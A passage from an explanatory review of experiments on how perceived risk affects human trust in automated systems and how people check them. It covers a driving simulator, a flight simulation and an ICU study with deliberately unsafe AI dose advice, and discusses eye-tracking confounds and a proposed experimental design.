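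| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of gaze on the tablet | 42.5% | 27.4% |

Each of these changes is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001 for each), although the gaze figures cover only 33 drivers and the takeover figures 34. Ebinger and colleagues also cite an earlier driving game in which players similarly took manual control more often in extreme situations, such as those with burning cars or corpses on the road.

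Trust changed more than gaze did. Relative to the spread between drivers, trust fell by 1.8 standard deviations and the tablet's share of gaze fell by 0.7. Relative to the spread in drivers' individual changes, the falls were 1.6 and 1.0. Two of the experiments with described risks also found larger changes in stated trust than in behaviour.

Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. Drivers were certainly right to watch the road more when the risk was higher. But the researchers had no benchmark for how much drivers needed to watch it in the high-risk drive, so spending 27% of the time on YouTube could have been far too much or perfectly reasonable.

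It is also hard to tell which change the drivers were responding to, because the high-risk drive added rain and small swerves as well as the threat to their pay. Rain alone makes the road harder to see, so a driver has to look longer to learn the same amount.

The third drive gives some idea of how swerves alone affect trust and gaze. It had no rain and no threat to drivers' pay, but the car twice swung into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by 31% on average when this happened early in the drive and by 35% when it happened late. Drivers also looked at the road more. In the high-risk drive, average trust was 34% lower than in the low-risk drive. The swerves in the third drive were much more alarming, so the similar figures don't show that the small swerves in the high-risk drive caused the whole difference. But the third drive does show that visible faults can change trust and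 gaze a lot when the stakes stay the same.

The timing of the questions probably made the fall in trust look larger. In the high-risk drive, the researchers asked about trust 10 seconds and 90 seconds after each swerve, so half of the ratings came just after the car had drifted towards the lane marking.

The takeovers themselves may have caused some of the change in gaze. Drivers have to look at the road while steering, and Ebinger and colleagues don't mention excluding manual driving from the gaze figures. If each takeover lasted a minute, the two extra ones would account for about 6 of the 15 percentage points by which the tablet's share fell.

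The low-risk drive always came first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that trust usually grows with use, so this order should have worked against their result. That is a fair answer for trust, but a weaker one for time spent looking at the tablet, because people who have just watched 15 minutes of videos may be less interested in the next 15.

The third drive also suggests that trust and gaze can recover at different speeds. Among drivers who experienced the early failure, monitoring fell back about as quickly as it had risen, but trust took longer to recover than it had taken to fall. Someone inferring trust from gaze would have concluded too early that trust had recovered. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers averaged gaze over whole minutes but measured trust at single moments, and they caution that their data can't show whether the difference is real.

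### Raising the stakes alone

Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, kept the automation the same and changed only the consequences of failure. In a simple flight simulation, forty people used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window while watching four gauges with the help of an alarm. In each 20-minute block, 14 alarms were real and 6 were false.

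Half of the participants, chosen at random, heard that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed badly. Nobody actually had to, but the threat worked. On a scale from 5 to 60, these participants rated the risk at 44 on average, compared with 30 for the others. Everyone did one block with an easy version of the joystick task and one with a hard version, and rated how well they thought the alarm performed:

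| Trust in the alarm's performance | Easy joystick task | Hard joystick task |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of repeating the experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 |

When the joystick task was hard, people with more to lose trusted the alarm more, the opposite of what happened in the driving simulator. The evidence is modest, since the data from the 38 people analyzed are 4.6 times as likely if the effect of workload depends on the threat as if it doesn't. Still, there is no sign in this study that higher stakes generally lower trust.

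One possible reason is that busy people with something to lose need the alarm, so they persuade themselves to trust it. An experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), which Sato and colleagues were trying to extend, suggests another. Trust fell when the joystick task was hard, and the researchers suspected that busy people saw too little of what the alarm did to judge it properly. If so, a threat could raise trust by making people watch the gauges more closely and notice that most alarms are real. More looking would then cause more trust, which would make it hard to treat looking as a sign of distrust.

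The threat applied to the joystick task as well as the gauges, so participants also had more reason to concentrate on the target. Sato and colleagues recorded how participants divided their gaze between the two tasks. But no group watched the gauges without the alarm, so a shift in gaze couldn't be attributed to trust in the alarm.

### Dangerous doses in intensive care

Three papers describe the same experiment from Imperial College London, so they count as one piece of evidence. They are *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025).

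In a mock hospital room, 38 intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors could examine a mannequin, read a paper chart and check a monitor before prescribing fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI system's recommended doses, with four kinds of explanation, and the doctors could change their prescriptions.

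There was no real AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and each doctor received four safe ones and two with dangerously high or low doses. The eye-tracking glasses worked for only 19 of the 38 doctors, so the first two rows below come from those 19 and the other two from all 38:

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations on the AI screen | 704 | 962 |
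| Fixations on the explanations | 75 | 94 |
| Would stop the AI's dose from reaching the patient | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted help from a senior doctor or a second opinion | 36% | 57% |

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes those who only asked for another opinion.

Doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. The 258 extra fixations add up to at least 35 seconds, at an average of more than 135 milliseconds per fixation. This difference was absent before the advice appeared, so the patients who received unsafe advice don't seem to have been harder to assess. But the doctors did not look significantly more at the explanations or go back significantly more to the chart, the monitor or the mannequin.

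These findings fit together when gaze is considered separately for each part of the screen. The screen showed the recommended doses and the explanations side by side, and Nagendran and colleagues report that nearly all of the doctors' extra looking went to the recommendation itself, where the dose looked wrong.

The doctors may have had little reason to look anywhere else, because they had already examined the patient and chosen a dose before the advice appeared. A doctor who has just prescribed a small dose doesn't need to reread the chart to see that an enormous one is dangerous. Festor and colleagues interpret this gaze pattern as "limited 'debugging'" of the advice, but the doctors could have done the checking in advance or from memory.

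On the dosing screen, counting only the doctor's fixations on the kidney results after the proposed dose appears can miss some of her checking. If she reads the results first, that count can be zero even though she has checked the dose against them. A researcher would need to count her earlier fixations too, or show her the dose and the results at the same time.

The doctors could also check advice by asking for a colleague's opinion. They wanted one in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. Doctors with less than five years' experience wanted one far more often than their seniors. For a junior doctor facing a strange recommendation, asking a colleague is probably a better check than rereading the chart, but an eye tracker aimed at the chart would not record it.

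The data don't show that doctors neglected the explanations. Going by the published margins of error, unsafe advice could have drawn anything from about 4 fewer fixations on the explanations to about 42 more. That range includes a 37% increase, the same as for the whole screen, which would be 28 more fixations. Nagendran and colleagues say that the sample was too small to detect a difference. The explanations for a given patient were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more closely could hardly have told a doctor which kind she had.

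A longer case also produces more fixations. In half of the unsafe cases, the experimenter playing the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. If the gaze count ran until the doctor left the room, some of the extra fixations may come from that argument. Doctors blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI areas as at the clinical ones. More blinking usually suggests less concentration, but people also blink more when they talk, and the doctors had to answer questions after the advice appeared.

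The 19 doctors with usable gaze data were also more junior than the group as a whole. By Festor and colleagues' figures, senior doctors made up 55% of the participants but only 32% of those with gaze data. The glasses therefore worked for roughly three-quarters of the juniors but under a third of the seniors. The gaze results mostly describe the less experienced doctors, although the researchers say they found no evidence of bias from the missing data.

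The researchers didn't measure trust, and the number of fixations on the AI areas wasn't clearly related to how far a doctor moved towards the recommended dose. They also varied the advice but not the stakes, since all six patients were gravely ill. Unsafe recommendations were more harmful to follow than safe ones, but they were also more clearly wrong, and either the harm or the obvious error could have held a doctor's attention. To study the stakes, the researchers would have had to show equally suspicious doses for patients whom an error would harm to different degrees.

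### Two reasons to look longer

The doctor with the dosing system has more reason to read the kidney results if she thinks the system makes more errors, or if she thinks an error would do more harm. The first belief means she trusts the system less, but the second doesn't have to.

To keep the sums short, suppose that a look at the results always reveals a wrong dose and never makes her overturn a right one. What the look saves her on average is then the error rate she expects multiplied by the loss from an error:

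| What changes | Expected error rate | Loss from an error | Average saving from a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| She trusts the system less | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| The stakes rise | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| The stakes rise and she trusts it more | 0.2% | 500 | 1 |

In the second and third rows, she has the same reason to look, so an eye tracker may well record the same fixations. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations predict the same data. Testing a thousand doctors instead of 40 wouldn't solve it, because a more precise average would still fit both explanations.

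The last row shows the reverse problem. Her gaze might not change, and a researcher might conclude that she had ignored the stakes, when she had noticed them and also come to trust the system more. The flight simulation results make this plausible.

The same ambiguity affects the driving study. The drivers' ratings show that trust fell, but not that this changed where they looked. Ebinger and colleagues report averages, and don't say whether the drivers who lost the most trust also cut their YouTube viewing the most. Even that pattern would only suggest that trust affected gaze, since anxiety might cause both changes. The link between gaze and trust is also inconsistent across studies, so it isn't enough on its own to establish the cause.

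### A comparison that could separate them

A careful doctor reads the kidney results more closely when the drug is dangerous, even if no computer is involved. Researchers can measure that ordinary caution in an experiment and subtract it.

The participants would prescribe with and without the system, and at low and high stakes. The experimenter would use the same patient records throughout and change only what a wrong dose would do, because real vitamins and real blood thinners differ in too many other ways. Here are invented averages for the time spent looking at the kidney results:

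| | Harmless error | Fatal error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 4.0 s | 6.0 s | 2.0 s |
| With the system | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 3.0 s |

When the stakes rise, doctors look for 2.0 seconds longer even without the AI system, so only the remaining second of the increase in the bottom row has to do with how they use the system. Researchers who had only the bottom row would find that looking time quadrupled, and might report a collapse in trust.

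The subtraction can reverse the conclusion. If the bottom row had gone from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds, the doctors would still be looking longer at high stakes, but the increase would be one second less than their ordinary caution would add. That would suggest that they rely on the system more when an error could kill.

It would suggest this only if seconds are the right scale. For the doctors with the system, the increase from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds is 100%, compared with 50% without the system, so in percentages the doctors with the system responded more strongly. The researchers have to choose the scale before they see the data. Dwell share would be a poor choice because doctors also spend time looking at the proposed dose when it is on the screen, so the kidney results would lose share even if everyone read them for just as long.

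The leftover second isn't a pure measure of doubt either. Suppose doctors get 20% of doses wrong alone and the system gets 2% wrong. Raising the loss from a wrong dose by 100 units then adds 20 units to the expected loss without the system and only 2 with it, before any checking. Doctors who know this might sensibly respond less to the stakes when they have the system, even if their trust hasn't changed. Equal increases in looking time in the two rows could therefore hide a loss of trust. But if doctors without the system have read everything there is to read after 6.0 seconds, higher stakes can't make them look any longer, and the difference between the rows would exaggerate the loss of trust.

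Asking the doctors what they believe would help, and the best question is something like "How many of the next 100 doses do you expect to be wrong?" If asked about trust in general, they may report less of it simply because the stakes are on their minds. The researchers should ask only occasionally, after a decision, because frequent questions about errors would encourage everyone to check.

They should also vary the system's reliability at both levels of stakes, so that they can see how strongly gaze responds to the error rate itself. Suppose some doctors learn that the system gets 10% of doses wrong instead of 2%, and they believe it:

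| Looking time with the system | Harmless error | Fatal error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of doses wrong | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 10% of doses wrong | 2.6 s | 5.6 s |

Eight more errors per 100 doses add 1.6 seconds of looking at either level of stakes, or 0.2 seconds per error. Suppose that doctors with the better system expect 2 wrong doses in 100 when an error would be harmless, but 5 in 100 when it would be fatal. The system is the same, so the higher stakes have made them doubt its accuracy more. The three extra expected errors would account for 0.6 seconds of looking. The 3.0-second increase would then consist of 2.0 seconds of ordinary caution, 0.6 seconds of doubt about the system, and 0.4 seconds of something else, such as fear of having to justify relying on the system if its error killed a patient.

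In real data, the effects of expected errors and their cost won't separate so neatly. An extra expected error may well add more looking time when errors are fatal, which the experiment would show. But it couldn't show whether doctors report their beliefs accurately, though paying them for good estimates might make their reports a little more accurate.

The bigger obstacle is the number of participants. The comparison combines four averages instead of two, and each adds random error. If 35 people are just enough to detect the 3.0-second increase, and the four averages are equally noisy, it would take about 630 people to detect the remaining one second with the same confidence. More prescriptions per person would reduce that number, though probably not to 35.

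The subtraction also doesn't work well for cars. Someone who drives without automation has to watch the road nearly all the time, so higher stakes can hardly increase how much they watch it. Ebinger and colleagues could instead keep the weather and the swerves the same in every drive, threaten participants' pay in only half of the drives, and shuffle the order. That would isolate the effect of the money. Asking drivers how often they expect the car to fail would show whether the threat changed that belief too.

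In George Mason University's *CXC* project, Vincenzo De Lillo is studying how perceived risk affects people's trust in an AI system and how they cross-check its outputs. The project will use eye tracking to see where people direct their attention and pupil size to measure their mental effort. A pilot study is running, and data collection for the first full study is due to begin in autumn 2026. The pupil measurements will need particular care because worry about a serious error can also widen the pupils.
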